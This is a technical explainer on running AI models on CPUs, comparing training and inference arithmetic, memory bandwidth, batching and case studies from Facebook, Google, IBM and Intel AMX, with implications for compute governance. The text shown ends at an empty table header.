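# CPUs as AI inference hardware: running models without accelerators, and what it means for compute governance

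## Why running a model suits a CPU better than training one

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs the operating system and ordinary programs on every computer, from laptops to data-centre servers. CPUs can also run AI models. The large language models behind popular chatbots usually run on "accelerators", which are chips built or adapted mainly for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). But many smaller models, such as those that rank products or flag suspicious card payments, run on servers without accelerators, and a language model of modest size will run on a laptop. Hardly anyone trains large models on CPUs.

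The difference between training and running a model matters for compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development by tracking or limiting the hardware it needs. Governance schemes mostly focus on accelerators. If people can run a trained model without one, these schemes give more control over training than over use. The size of this difference depends on how many arithmetic operations a job takes, how many bytes the chip has to read to do it, and how fast the chip can do each.

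### The chips and their memory

A CPU core works through a sequence of instructions very fast. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to GPU programming describes a CPU as running a few tens of such sequences in parallel and a GPU as running thousands, each more slowly. CPU designers use many of their transistors for caches (small, fast memories on the chip) and for the circuitry that controls the flow of instructions, while GPU designers use more of theirs for arithmetic. The largest server CPUs can run more than a few tens of sequences at once. Intel's Xeon 6980P, for example, has 128 cores, according to Supermicro's *CPU Information*.

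GPUs suit neural networks because most of the computation is matrix multiplication. A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers arranged in large grids, and a chip runs the model by multiplying these grids by numbers that represent the input. Each entry in the result can be computed independently, so a GPU with thousands of arithmetic units can compute thousands of entries at once.

CPU makers have responded by adding matrix units, circuits inside each core that multiply small matrices in one instruction. According to Intel, its version, AMX, has eight one-kilobyte registers, which hold small blocks of a matrix, and an engine that multiplies the blocks. *DualPace* (Lin, Wu and Chow, 2026) cites measurements of 20 trillion operations per second on Sapphire Rapids, an earlier generation of Intel server chips, and 40 trillion on Granite Rapids, the generation that includes the 6980P. Those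 speeds are up to 4.5 and 9 times, respectively, what the older AVX-512 instructions deliver.

Weights are far too big for the caches, so they sit in separate memory, which also differs between CPUs and GPUs. Servers use DDR modules that plug into the circuit board, while data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies mounted right beside the processor. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, put a typical DDR5 module at 64 gigabytes (GB) and 51 GB per second, and a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, at 48 GB and 1,638 GB per second. The stack holds less but delivers data 32 times as fast. HBM is also expensive. Its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DDR4 memory fell to roughly half its 2022 price before a surge in 2026 raised all memory prices.

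### Counting the arithmetic

Training sets the model's weights. Software feeds the model batches of text and compares its prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that follows in the text. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. The list of those effects, one number per weight, is called the gradient. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, with the weights fixed.

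Language model inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. To avoid reprocessing the entire text at every step, the software saves some intermediate results for each past token in a KV cache. Ma and Patterson point out that prefill, unlike decode, resembles training because the chip has many tokens to work on at once.

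The cost of all this in arithmetic follows from a simple count. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reckon that passing one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP). The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), spells out the reason: each token involves one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes two sets of gradients, one for the weights and one for the intermediate results. Each set costs about as much as the forward pass. The total is three times 2N:

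- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so "parameters" here means only that part. Both rules leave out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count, which is 12% higher than the training rule's estimate for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 13% higher for Llama 2 13B. Errors of that size are too small to affect comparisons between quantities that differ by many orders of magnitude.

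A model with 8 billion parameters is small by current standards but useful. Training one on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23, FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026) lists the same estimate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 1.7 × 10^24 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, whose developers used 36 trillion tokens. At inference, the 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 billion FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes 8 trillion. The 15-trillion-token training run therefore uses as much compute as about 90 billion such answers, more than ten for every person alive.

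### The bandwidth ceiling

Memory keeps a chip that performs 40 trillion operations per second far below the 2,500 tokens per second that its arithmetic would allow for a single user of this model. Decoding each token uses every weight once (or, in a mixture-of-experts model, every active weight). The weights take up gigabytes and the 6980P has 504 megabytes of cache, so the chip has to fetch them from memory again for each token. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) illustrates the effect by varying clock speed in an accelerator design. Arithmetic limited decode speed up to 400 megahertz, and memory limited it from 600 megahertz upward.

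This gives a second rule, for one user at a time:

- tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The denominator depends on how many bits each weight occupies. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB. Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, which makes the answers somewhat worse. The model shrinks to 8 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits, which doubles and quadruples the ceiling.

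A DDR5 memory channel moves 8 bytes per transfer, so a desktop with two channels at 5,600 million transfers per second has a peak bandwidth of 90 GB per second. Intel's Xeon 6900P series, which includes the 6980P, has twelve channels. Its peak is 614 GB per second with standard DDR5-6400, which Intel (2024) used in its own benchmarks. More expensive modules called MRDIMMs raise the peak to 845 GB per second, the figure in heise's *Intel Xeon 6*. NVIDIA lists 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second for the H100, the GPU it introduced in 2022.

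| Hardware | Peak bandwidth | Ceiling at 16 bits | Ceiling at 8 bits | Ceiling at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, two DDR5-5600 channels | 90 GB/s | 6 tokens/s | 11 tokens/s | 22 tokens/s |
| Xeon 6900P, DDR5-6400 | 614 GB/s | 38 tokens/s | 77 tokens/s | 154 tokens/s |
| Xeon 6900P, MRDIMM-8800 | 845 GB/s | 53 tokens/s | 106 tokens/s | 211 tokens/s |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 209 tokens/s | about 420 tokens/s | about 840 tokens/s |

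An ordinary desktop can hold a conversation because eleven tokens per second is six to ten words per second, faster than most people read. The H100's enormous arithmetic capacity does little for a lone user. At 420 tokens per second, the H100 would perform 6.7 trillion operations per second, under 1% of its peak. The server CPU at 77 tokens per second would perform 1.2 trillion, about 3% of the measured Granite Rapids speed. Both chips have spare arithmetic capacity, so the GPU's only remaining advantage is its bandwidth, which is 5.5 times the CPU's.

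All the bandwidths in the table are theoretical peaks, and real systems fall short of them by margins that vary widely. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decode on four NVIDIA GPUs. With default software and 16-bit weights, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78% of the bandwidth ceiling on the L4, which has 300 GB per second, but only 30% on the H100. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but was only a little over four times as fast. Part of the shortfall came from the host computer's CPU, which has to launch each of the many small programs that make up one decoding step. On a slow GPU, the launches overlap with the memory reads and add little time. When Chen recorded the whole sequence of launches and replayed it in one go, a similar model ran 26% faster on the H100 and 3% faster on the L4.

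Quantization can also speed up decoding less than expected. Going from 16 to 4 bits should make decoding about four times as fast on the L4. Of the three software packages Chen tried, one made it 3.6 times as fast, another 1.4 times, and the third hardly any faster.

A long conversation lowers the maximum speed, because the chip must read the KV cache as well as the weights at every step. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, or 1.07 GB at 8,192 tokens, which would slow the server CPU from 77 tokens per second to 68. Speculative decoding increases speed by using a method that needs less computation to guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks in a single pass over its weights. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that this can make generation up to twice as fast. The rule then limits passes over the weights per second,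 and each pass can yield more than one token.

Prefill differs because the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. A prompt of 1,000 tokens requires 16 trillion FLOP on the example model, but the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all 1,000 tokens. The server CPU reads the weights in 13 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes it 0.4 seconds at 40 trillion operations per second, and would take 16 seconds on a CPU that managed only one trillion. An H100 sustaining 400 trillion would finish in 0.04 seconds. CPUs therefore work best with short prompts and long answers, and users who paste in whole documents will notice the delay.

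Memory bandwidth is rising for both GPUs and CPUs. Ma and Patterson list eight HBM4 stacks for NVIDIA's Rubin generation, at up to 2,048 GB per second each. That gives a total of 16.4 TB per second and a ceiling of about 2,000 tokens per second for the example model. According to HotHardware's *Intel Says Memory Bandwidth Drives AI Performance More Than Compute*, AMD's server CPU code-named Venice should combine sixteen memory channels with modules running at up to 12,800 million transfers per second. Its bandwidth would be 1.6 TB per second and its ceiling about 205 tokens per second. On these figures, CPUs would run the model at roughly two and a half times today's speed, but the gap to the best GPU would widen to a factor of ten.

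### The same model in training

A training batch holds millions of tokens, so the chip reuses each weight many times after fetching it from memory. Training speed therefore depends mainly on arithmetic capacity, much of which sits idle during decode.

At a sustained 100 trillion FLOP per second, one server CPU would take 7.2 billion seconds, or about 228 years, to perform the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP of the example. That speed is a generous assumption. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) gives Granite Rapids a theoretical peak of 784 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which means about half as many at the 16 bits usual in training, but the measured speed that Lin and colleagues cite is 40 trillion. At that speed, the same work would take about 570 years.

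A thousand H100s sustaining 400 trillion operations per second each would finish in 21 days. This rate is realistic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 400 trillion per GPU, 41% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, for one stage of training Meta's largest model of 2024. The much smaller runs behind *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for open models, averaged 558 trillion. NVIDIA's datasheet lists a peak of 1,979 trillion, but that assumes the chip can skip zeros in a fixed pattern.

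Comparing one CPU with a thousand GPUs exaggerates the difference between the chips. A single H100 would need 57 years to train the model, which is also too long to be useful to a developer. On paper, 4,000 server CPUs at the generous rate, or 10,000 at the measured one, would match the thousand GPUs, and large cloud companies own far more CPUs than that. So arithmetic alone does not rule out training on CPUs, but it does show that training needs thousands of chips working on one model at the same time. For inference, an operator can spread 90 billion answers over any number of machines that don't communicate with each other, and each machine is useful by itself.

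### What else stands in the way of CPU training

Chips that train a model together have to keep their copies of it identical. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds all the weights and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients before updating their copies. For the example model, a gradient at 16 bits per weight is 16 GB. With batches of 16 million tokens, as in one stage of training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, the thousand H100s spend just under two seconds on arithmetic per batch and exchange gradients about 940,000 times during the run.

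Meta linked its GPUs at 400 gigabits per second. Sending 16 GB once at that speed takes a third of a second, and software can overlap much of the transfer with computation. Over a 10-gigabit connection, it would take 13 seconds, and the chips would be idle most of the time. The links between H100s inside a server are faster still, at 900 GB per second. Engineers can give CPUs a fast network too, and the supercomputers Fugaku and LineShine have trained language models on CPUs alone, but a room full of ordinary servers cannot replace such a machine.

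Training also needs far more working memory than inference. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses the example of a 13-billion-parameter model. Inference takes 26 GB for the weights at 16 bits, plus the KV cache. Training might take 40 GB for the weights, another 100 GB for optimizer state (running statistics used to choose the size of each weight's next adjustment), and about 2.5 TB for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs again. CPU servers have the advantage in capacity, since they can hold a terabyte or more of DDR, but their memory is slower. At peak bandwidth, one Xeon would take about 8 seconds to write 2.5 TB to memory and read it back, while one H100 would take about 1.5 seconds.

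Training on CPUs also uses more electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a Xeon 6980P up to 500. The 21-day run would use around 350 megawatt-hours on the GPUs, compared with 1,000 on the 4,000 CPUs of the generous case and 2,500 on the 10,000 of the measured case. These figures exclude cooling, memory and networking. *Memory Access Characterization of Large Language Models in CPU Environment* (Banasik, 2025) describes the same trade-off for inference, where the CPU draws less power at any moment but runs so much longer that it uses more energy in total. The extra energy matters little to someone chatting with a model on a laptop, but it is enough to make a developer with a budget for thousands of chips choose GPUs.

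Software also makes CPUs better suited to inference than to training. NVIDIA released CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, in 2006, and many AI frameworks now get their speed from GPU libraries built on it. Li, in *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration*, attributes the dominance of GPUs in training to the convenience of CUDA and the ease of linking many GPUs together, and notes that inference runs on a wider range of hardware. Intel does support training on AMX, but a team using it would lack much of the tuning that GPU users take for granted. CPU software has gaps even for inference. In tests for *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), switching off AMX severely degraded the performance of an 8-bit model, because Intel's library had no version of the 8-bit routines for the older instructions.

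### Many users at once

The bandwidth ceiling applies when a server handles one user at a time. A busy service can avoid it by batching, which means fetching each weight once and applying it to many users' next tokens. With 30 users, one pass over the weights yields 30 tokens and takes 30 times the arithmetic, but reads almost the same number of bytes. At some batch size, arithmetic therefore becomes the limit, as it is in training. *How To Scale Your Model* puts that point at 240 simultaneous users for Google's TPU v5e with 16-bit weights, and at 120 with 8-bit weights.

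For the example model at 8 bits, a server CPU that performs 40 trillion operations per second reaches the crossover at about 33 users and can produce at most 2,500 tokens per second in total. An H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations per second reaches it at about 60 users and can produce at most 25,000, so the GPU's lead grows from 5.5 times to 10 times.

Lin and colleagues cite tests in which a Sapphire Rapids CPU reached 15 to 35% of the H100's throughput on work limited by memory, and 4 to 11% on work limited by arithmetic. The GPU was therefore three to seven times as fast on memory-limited work and nine to twenty-five times as fast on arithmetic-limited work. Datasheets suggest the opposite pattern. On theoretical peaks, the H100 has 5.5 times the Xeon's bandwidth but only about 2.5 times its 16-bit arithmetic, so its lead should shrink as the batch grows. How much the lead grows on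 newer CPUs depends on how much of their theoretical performance software can achieve.

A single CPU also shifts from being limited by how fast it gets data to being limited by how fast it does arithmetic as the batch size grows. *Confidential LLM Inference* tested a model at 16 bits with the CPU's matrix unit on and off. At small batch sizes, the unit improved performance by 1 to 4%, because faster arithmetic helps little when the chip is waiting for data. At large batch sizes, it improved performance by hundreds of percent.

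Batching has a limit because users can share the weights but each needs a separate KV cache. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates the throughput of Llama 2 13B on eight TPUs when every conversation is 8,192 tokens long. One user gets about 200 tokens per second, and eight users together get 659. With 240 users, the total would be only 964 even if their caches fitted into memory, but the chips run out of room at around 16 users. Shrinking each cache to a fifth, as newer model designs do, raises the total for 240 users to about 4,500. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports the same flattening in measurements on a GPU.

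In long conversations, most of the bytes read in each step come from caches, so bandwidth becomes the limit again and the CPU's disadvantage shrinks. With sixty users at 8,192 tokens each, the example model would read 72 GB per step. The H100 could deliver at most about 2,800 tokens per second across all sixty users and the Xeon about 510, the same factor of 5.5 as before. Someone running a model privately has a batch of one, but a company with thousands of customers asking short questions will still want accelerators because it can fill large batches all day.

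## Recommendation, ranking and fraud scoring on ordinary servers

At the end of 2017, Facebook still ran nearly all its deployed models on CPUs, even though it had more than two billion users, enough to fill large batches all day. These models ranked posts and advertisements, caught spam, recognized faces and translated text. Google had also used ordinary servers for such work until a 2013 forecast led it to design an accelerator. Facebook, now Meta, continued to use CPUs for several years longer, but has since moved its main ranking models to accelerators too.

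### Facebook's CPU fleet

*Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) lists the hardware used for Facebook's main AI services. The last column of the table below compares the server capacity each service needed for inference, with the smallest services set at 1.

| Service | Task | Trained on | Served on | Inference capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed | Ranking posts | CPUs | CPUs | 100 |
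| Search | Finding people, photos, events | Varied by type of search | CPUs | 10 |
| Lumos | Understanding images | GPUs | CPUs | 10 |
| Facer | Recognizing faces | GPUs, then CPUs for each user's model | CPUs | 10 |
| Translation | Translating posts | GPUs | CPUs | 1 |
| Speech recognition | Captioning video | GPUs | CPUs | 1 |
| Sigma | Detecting spam, payment fraud and other anomalies | CPUs | CPUs | 1 |

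Facebook trained its image, translation and speech models on GPUs and ran them on CPUs, as the arithmetic would suggest. Sigma used no GPUs, and News Feed used them only for some offline training. GPUs usually trained models faster, but Facebook had far more CPUs available. A shortage of accelerators in 2018 would have delayed its work on photos and speech but barely affected News Feed, its largest AI service.

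Facebook ran most inference on its standard production machines. The smaller type had one processor and 32 GB of memory, and engineers moved models onto it whenever they could because it cost less and used less power. Facebook also had CPU servers in nearly every region where it had data centres. It had at first put all its production GPUs in one region, where an accident could have cut them all off at once.

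### What a recommendation model computes

Recommendation models took up about 79% of the processor time that a Facebook data centre spent on AI inference, according to *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2019). When someone opens the feed, thousands of posts may be eligible. A light model cuts the list down, and a heavier one ranks the remaining posts by estimating the probability that this person will click on each.

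The model takes in plain numbers, such as the user's age, and categories with a huge number of possible values, such as which of tens of thousands of videos the user has watched. Written out in full, a category input would be a very long row of zeros with a few ones in it, and if the software multiplied that row by a matrix, nearly all the multiplications would be by zero. The software instead keeps an embedding table, which has a row of typically 32 or 64 numbers for every possible value. It looks up the rows for the few values that apply and adds them together. The plain numbers pass through some small layers of matrix multiplication. The software then joins the two results, and a last set of layers turns them into the click probability.

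The lookups need very little arithmetic. A row of 32 numbers at 4 bytes each is 128 bytes, and adding it to a running total takes 32 additions, or one operation for every four bytes. Gupta and colleagues report the same ratio, 0.25 operations per byte, compared with 18 for an ordinary layer of matrix multiplication and 141 for a layer of an image-recognition model. Even a language model answering one user with 8-bit weights performs 2 operations per byte. An accelerator's thousands of arithmetic units would have been almost entirely idle during the lookups.

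The rows are also scattered through memory, so caches help little. On Intel's Broadwell server chip, a lookup missed the cache 8 times per thousand instructions, compared with 0.2 times for a layer of matrix multiplication. Yet the lookups used only about 1 GB per second of the 77 available, which suggests that the processor was waiting for individual reads to arrive. Independent cores handle this well because each can run its own copy of a model, so the waits overlap. When the researchers ran eight copies of the most lookup-heavy model on one machine, each copy took 2.6 times as long, so the machine did about three times the work of a single copy.

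Memory capacity favoured CPUs even more. One model's tables could take up tens of gigabytes. The servers in the study had 256 GB each, while the GPUs that Facebook installed in 2017 had 16 GB. Park, Naumov and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers*, noted that high-bandwidth memory could speed up the table lookups but had too little capacity.

A ranking request also had to finish within tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and the system abandoned any that ran late, which made the recommendations worse. Collecting the large batches that suit a GPU uses up some of that time. On the Broadwell chip, scoring one post took between 0.04 and 0.6 milliseconds, depending on the model, so a single core could score a hundred posts in 60 milliseconds with the slowest of the three models tested.

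Some recommendation models suited CPUs less well. Lookups took 80% of the running time in the lookup-heavy model, but matrix multiplication took over 96% in a model with larger layers. An accelerator could have sped up the second model considerably, and the matrix part of Facebook's models was about to grow.

### Spare servers and Google's forecast

A company that serves the public has to own enough servers for its busiest hour. At other times many of them sit idle, and since the company has already paid for them, extra work costs only electricity. The electricity bill also rises less than in proportion to the work. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that an Intel server running an image model drew 56% of its full-load power at 10% load, so ten times the load took less than twice the power.

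Facebook trained models during hours when its servers were idle, since a training job can wait for the night and stop when traffic returns. Those hours were less useful for inference, because people want their feeds ranked while they are online, when the servers are busy. CPUs were attractive for inference because Facebook could use servers it already bought in bulk instead of running a separate fleet of different machines.

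Google's engineers had reasoned similarly. From 2006 they discussed putting GPUs or custom chips into the company's data centres, and concluded that the few programs that would benefit could run "virtually for free" on excess capacity. They changed their minds in 2013, after projecting that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognize speech would require Google to double its data centres. Spare servers could not absorb that much work, so Google would have to buy new hardware, and CPUs were a very expensive way to get so much arithmetic. Google designed the first TPU for inference, had it working in data centres within 15 months, and bought GPUs for training.

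That TPU had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers and a peak speed of 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues compared it with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an NVIDIA K80 GPU on six models that represented 95% of Google's inference demand. The TPU was 14.5 times as fast as the CPU by the geometric mean of the six models, and 29 times as fast when each model was weighted by how much Google used it. These averages are the source of the claim that the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than CPUs and GPUs of its day, although its lead over the GPU was 13 to 15 times. Results for individual models ranged from 71 times the CPU's speed on an image model to 1.2 times on one that processed sequences.

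Response time accounts for much of the gap. For one of the six models, the developers required 99% of answers to arrive within 7 milliseconds:

| Chip | Batch size | Response time (99th percentile) | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 16 | 7.2 ms | 5,482 |
| CPU | 64 | 21.3 ms | 13,194 |
| GPU | 16 | 6.7 ms | 13,461 |
| GPU | 64 | 8.3 ms | 36,465 |
| TPU | 200 | 7.0 ms | 225,000 |

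Larger batches would have more than doubled the CPU's output, but responses would have taken three times as long as the limit allowed. The TPU could process 200 requests in a batch and still meet the limit. It had less memory bandwidth than the CPU, 34 GB per second against 51, but the larger batches made up for this. Google was testing its own chip, and it excluded NVIDIA's Maxwell GPUs because their on-chip memory lacked the error protection it required. The comparison may therefore understate the performance of the GPUs then on the market.

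The differences between the two companies' models largely explain why they chose different hardware. Google's six models had between 5 million and 100 million weights each, and performed 64 to nearly 2,900 operations per byte of weights. Facebook's embedding tables had more than 10 billion parameters and needed very little arithmetic. The first TPU had 8 GB of memory for weights, so it would have been poorly suited to storing them. TPUs could still be used for ranking, and Google ran RankBrain, part of its search ranking, on them.

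Demand was also growing for different applications at Google and Facebook. Speech recognition, the cause of Google's alarm, used a hundredth as much capacity as News Feed at Facebook. Park and colleagues also caution that models were changing so fast that custom chips designed for old models could easily be inefficient for new ones.

### Fraud scoring inside the mainframe

Banks that want to score card payments for fraud often already have the data on a mainframe. *IBM Telum II processor and IBM Spyre Accelerator chip for AI* (Berry, 2024) cites an estimate that IBM's mainframes handle 70% of the world's transactions by value. Sending each payment to another server for scoring makes the customer wait longer. According to a paper published by IBM, banks often score only a sample of transactions, sometimes as little as 10 or 20%.

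In 2021 IBM introduced Telum, a mainframe CPU with an AI unit on the same chip. IBM calls it an accelerator, but the unit is part of the processor, much like the matrix units in Intel's chips, except that all the cores share it. The program that handles a payment can therefore run the fraud model without sending data over a network. IBM (2024) gave a speed of 24 trillion operations per second for the unit in Telum's successor, Telum II, close to the 20 trillion measured on Intel's Sapphire Rapids. Eight of these units can share work within one drawer of a mainframe.

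Reed (2022), writing for IBM, put the capacity of the z16, the first mainframe with Telum, at 300 billion inferences a day with a delay of one millisecond. IBM (2025) reports more than 450 billion a day with the same delay for the z17, which has Telum II. The z17 figure works out to about 5.2 million inferences per second, or some 55 a day for every person alive, so it reflects the machine's capacity rather than any bank's actual workload.

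IBM quotes the same figure of 450 billion for LinuxONE Emperor 5, a related machine with the same processor. According to IBM's footnotes, engineers extrapolated the figure from a test in which a small part of the machine ran a synthetic fraud model, scoring 160 transactions at a time. The machine would probably not reach that rate with payments that arrive one by one.

According to the same page, one of the on-chip units matched the throughput of 13 cores in a separate Intel server. Intel's largest server chips have 128 cores, so an ordinary CPU has plenty of computing power for fraud scoring. The case for Telum is mostly that it runs the model where the data already are.

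### How Meta's ranking models left the CPU

By 2021 Facebook's demand for inference was outgrowing its CPUs, as Google had foreseen for itself in 2013. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of servers the company used for inference had grown five- to sevenfold in two years. Embedding tables had grown from tens of billions of parameters to hundreds of billions. A new recommendation model had twice the parameters of the models in service and needed five times the arithmetic, and it had to score 150 to 180 items within about 100 milliseconds. CPUs could not run it "easily or efficiently", although they remained useful for many other models.

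Facebook's first remedy for the capacity problem of 2018 was to attach six small accelerator cards to each CPU. Each card drew 13 watts and had 16 GB of low-power memory rather than HBM. Together, the six cards and the CPU's own 64 GB provided 160 GB for the tables, many of which the engineers quantized and spread across the cards.

The models soon outgrew the cards as well. According to The Next Platform's report on a 2023 talk by Meta's engineers, the company turned to GPUs, found them inefficient and expensive for these models, and designed its own chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). Some inference still ran on CPUs at that point. Maddury and Kansal (2024) also noted in a presentation that demand for generative AI had made GPUs hard to get.

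*Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the final stage of ranking now takes 0.2 to 2 billion operations per candidate, or up to 200 billion for a hundred candidates. The Haswell chip in Google's comparison, with a peak of 1.3 trillion floating-point operations per second, would need about 150 milliseconds for this and miss the deadline. A current server CPU at 40 trillion would need 5 milliseconds. A modern CPU could therefore still rank a feed in time, but serving billions of users this way would be expensive. The Xeon 6980P draws up to 500 watts, while MTIA 2i, the chip described in the paper, draws up to 85 watts and has a peak of 177 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

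MTIA 2i has no HBM either. Its main memory delivers 205 GB per second, a third of the Xeon's bandwidth, so its advantage over a CPU is low-cost arithmetic. Meta puts the total cost of buying and running the chips at 44% below that of GPUs for the models it has moved to them. Models that do not suit MTIA 2i can stay on GPUs.

By March 2026 Meta had hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in production, according to its *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), and could run the same models on MTIA and GPUs. A shortage of accelerators would now directly affect the feed. Meta could presumably fall back on simpler models that run on CPUs, like those it used in 2018, but the rankings would be worse.

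Training has also moved to accelerators. Meta (2026) trains recommendation models on MTIA 300, a newer chip that does have HBM (216 GB). Embedding tables can still make up over 99% of a model's parameters, but they no longer keep training on CPUs, because Meta splits them across many accelerators (40 for one model with 150 billion parameters) and connects these through fast network links built into the chip. Each accelerator still comes with a CPU, which can take over some of the calculations that update the weights.

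## Language models on server CPUs with matrix units

Ranking a hundred candidates with Meta's current models takes up to 200 billion operations. A language model with 8 billion parameters performs that many in about a dozen tokens, so serving it takes far more arithmetic than ranking a feed. CPU makers have added matrix units to do that arithmetic. *A Growing Yard*, an August 2024 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives two reasons for building these units into CPUs when accelerators exist. Moving data between a CPU and an accelerator takes time, which matters when a user is waiting for an answer, and code that sends work to another chip is harder to write.

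### How AMX multiplies matrices

Intel's older AVX-512 instructions work on rows of numbers. One instruction multiplies 64 eight-bit numbers by their counterparts in another row of 64 and adds up the products in small groups. Matrix multiplication uses every number many times, so the core has to issue many of these instructions and keep supplying the same numbers. AMX works on two-dimensional blocks instead. Each of its eight registers, called tiles, has 16 rows of 64 bytes, according to Na, Jeong and colleagues in *Understanding Performance Implications of LLM Inference on CPUs*. A row holds 64 numbers at 8 bits or 32 at 16 bits.

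WikiChip Fuse's *The x86 Advanced Matrix Extension (AMX) Brings Matrix Operations* describes how a program multiplies two matrices with AMX. The program sets the shape of the tiles once, at the start. It then loads a block from each matrix into a tile, and a single instruction multiplies the blocks and adds the result to a third tile. The program repeats this with the next pair of blocks until the third tile holds a finished piece of the answer, then writes that piece to memory. AMX began with twelve instructions. Programs still use AVX-512 for the steps between matrix multiplications.

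With full tiles of 8-bit numbers, one instruction multiplies 16 rows by 16 columns, each 64 numbers long. That takes 16 × 16 × 64, or 16,384, multiplications and as many additions. The 256 sums take up 4 bytes each, so they fill the third tile. Intel's *Performance Index* gives a peak of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle for each core, so the instruction takes 16 cycles at that rate. AVX-512 peaks at 256 operations per cycle, so the same work would take 128 cycles.

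Na and colleagues list peak 16-bit throughput for the same chip with and without AMX, and the peak with AMX is eight times higher, the same gain as at 8 bits. Intel quotes a sixteenfold difference for 16-bit numbers, with 1,024 operations per cycle using AMX and 64 without it, but the 64 is for 32-bit numbers, according to a product brief from Intel (2022). In its own small test of matrix multiplication on pre-production chips, Intel measured a gain of 7.8 times. Lin and colleagues cite measured gains of at most 4.5 times for the same generation of chips.

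The first version of AMX accepts 8-bit integers and bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit floating-point number but fewer significant digits. Software must expand 4-bit weights before AMX can multiply them. Quantizing weights to 4 bits therefore speeds up the memory reads that limit decode, but not the arithmetic that limits prefill. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can multiply 4-bit numbers directly.

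Arm's counterpart to AMX is the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), which also keeps a two-dimensional block of results inside the processor and adds to it with each multiply instruction. IBM has a similar extension for its Power chips. According to *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy*, AMD's Genoa and Turin server chips rely on vector instructions, so an "AI-optimized" server CPU may lack a matrix unit.

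### A Xeon against two GPUs

Na and colleagues ran eight of Meta's open-weight models, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, on two Intel CPUs and two NVIDIA GPUs. They used 16-bit weights, 128-token prompts and 32-token answers, and varied the batch size from 1 to 32.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit operations per second | Fast memory | Measured bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8352Y (no AMX) | 9 trillion | None | 156 GB/s |
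| Xeon Max 9468 (AMX) | 103 trillion | 64 GB HBM | 588 GB/s from HBM, 234 GB/s from DDR5 |
| A100 | 312 trillion | 40 GB HBM | 1,300 GB/s |
| H100 | 756 trillion | 80 GB HBM | 1,754 GB/s |

The Xeon Max's peak is the product of 1,024 operations per cycle, 48 cores and 2.1 billion cycles per second. Some Xeons exceed US export-control thresholds under the same kind of calculation. The Xeon Max is unusual among server CPUs in having HBM, but Intel's newer Xeon 6900P reaches similar bandwidth with ordinary memory modules. The H100 in this test was the version that plugs into a standard expansion slot, which has about half the memory bandwidth of the H100 in the earlier examples.

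The Xeon Max produced 3.2 to 6.3 times as many tokens per second as the older Xeon, depending on batch size. Prefill was 6.3 to 9.1 times as fast, and decode was 2.7 to 5.5 times as fast. Na and colleagues attribute the gain in prefill to AMX and the gain in decode to HBM, which is consistent with prefill being limited by compute and decode by memory bandwidth. However, the newer chip also has more cores and larger caches, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the matrix unit.

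Quadrupling the number of cores from 12 to 48 raised throughput by a factor of only 1.8. The model ran slower on all 96 cores than on 48, because data then had to cross the link between the server's two processors. An operator with a two-processor server may therefore do better to run a separate copy of a small model on each processor.

The next table gives the GPUs' speeds as multiples of the Xeon Max's speed. A figure below 1 means the Xeon was faster.

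| Model | A100, batch 1 | H100, batch 1 | A100, batch 16 | H100, batch 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
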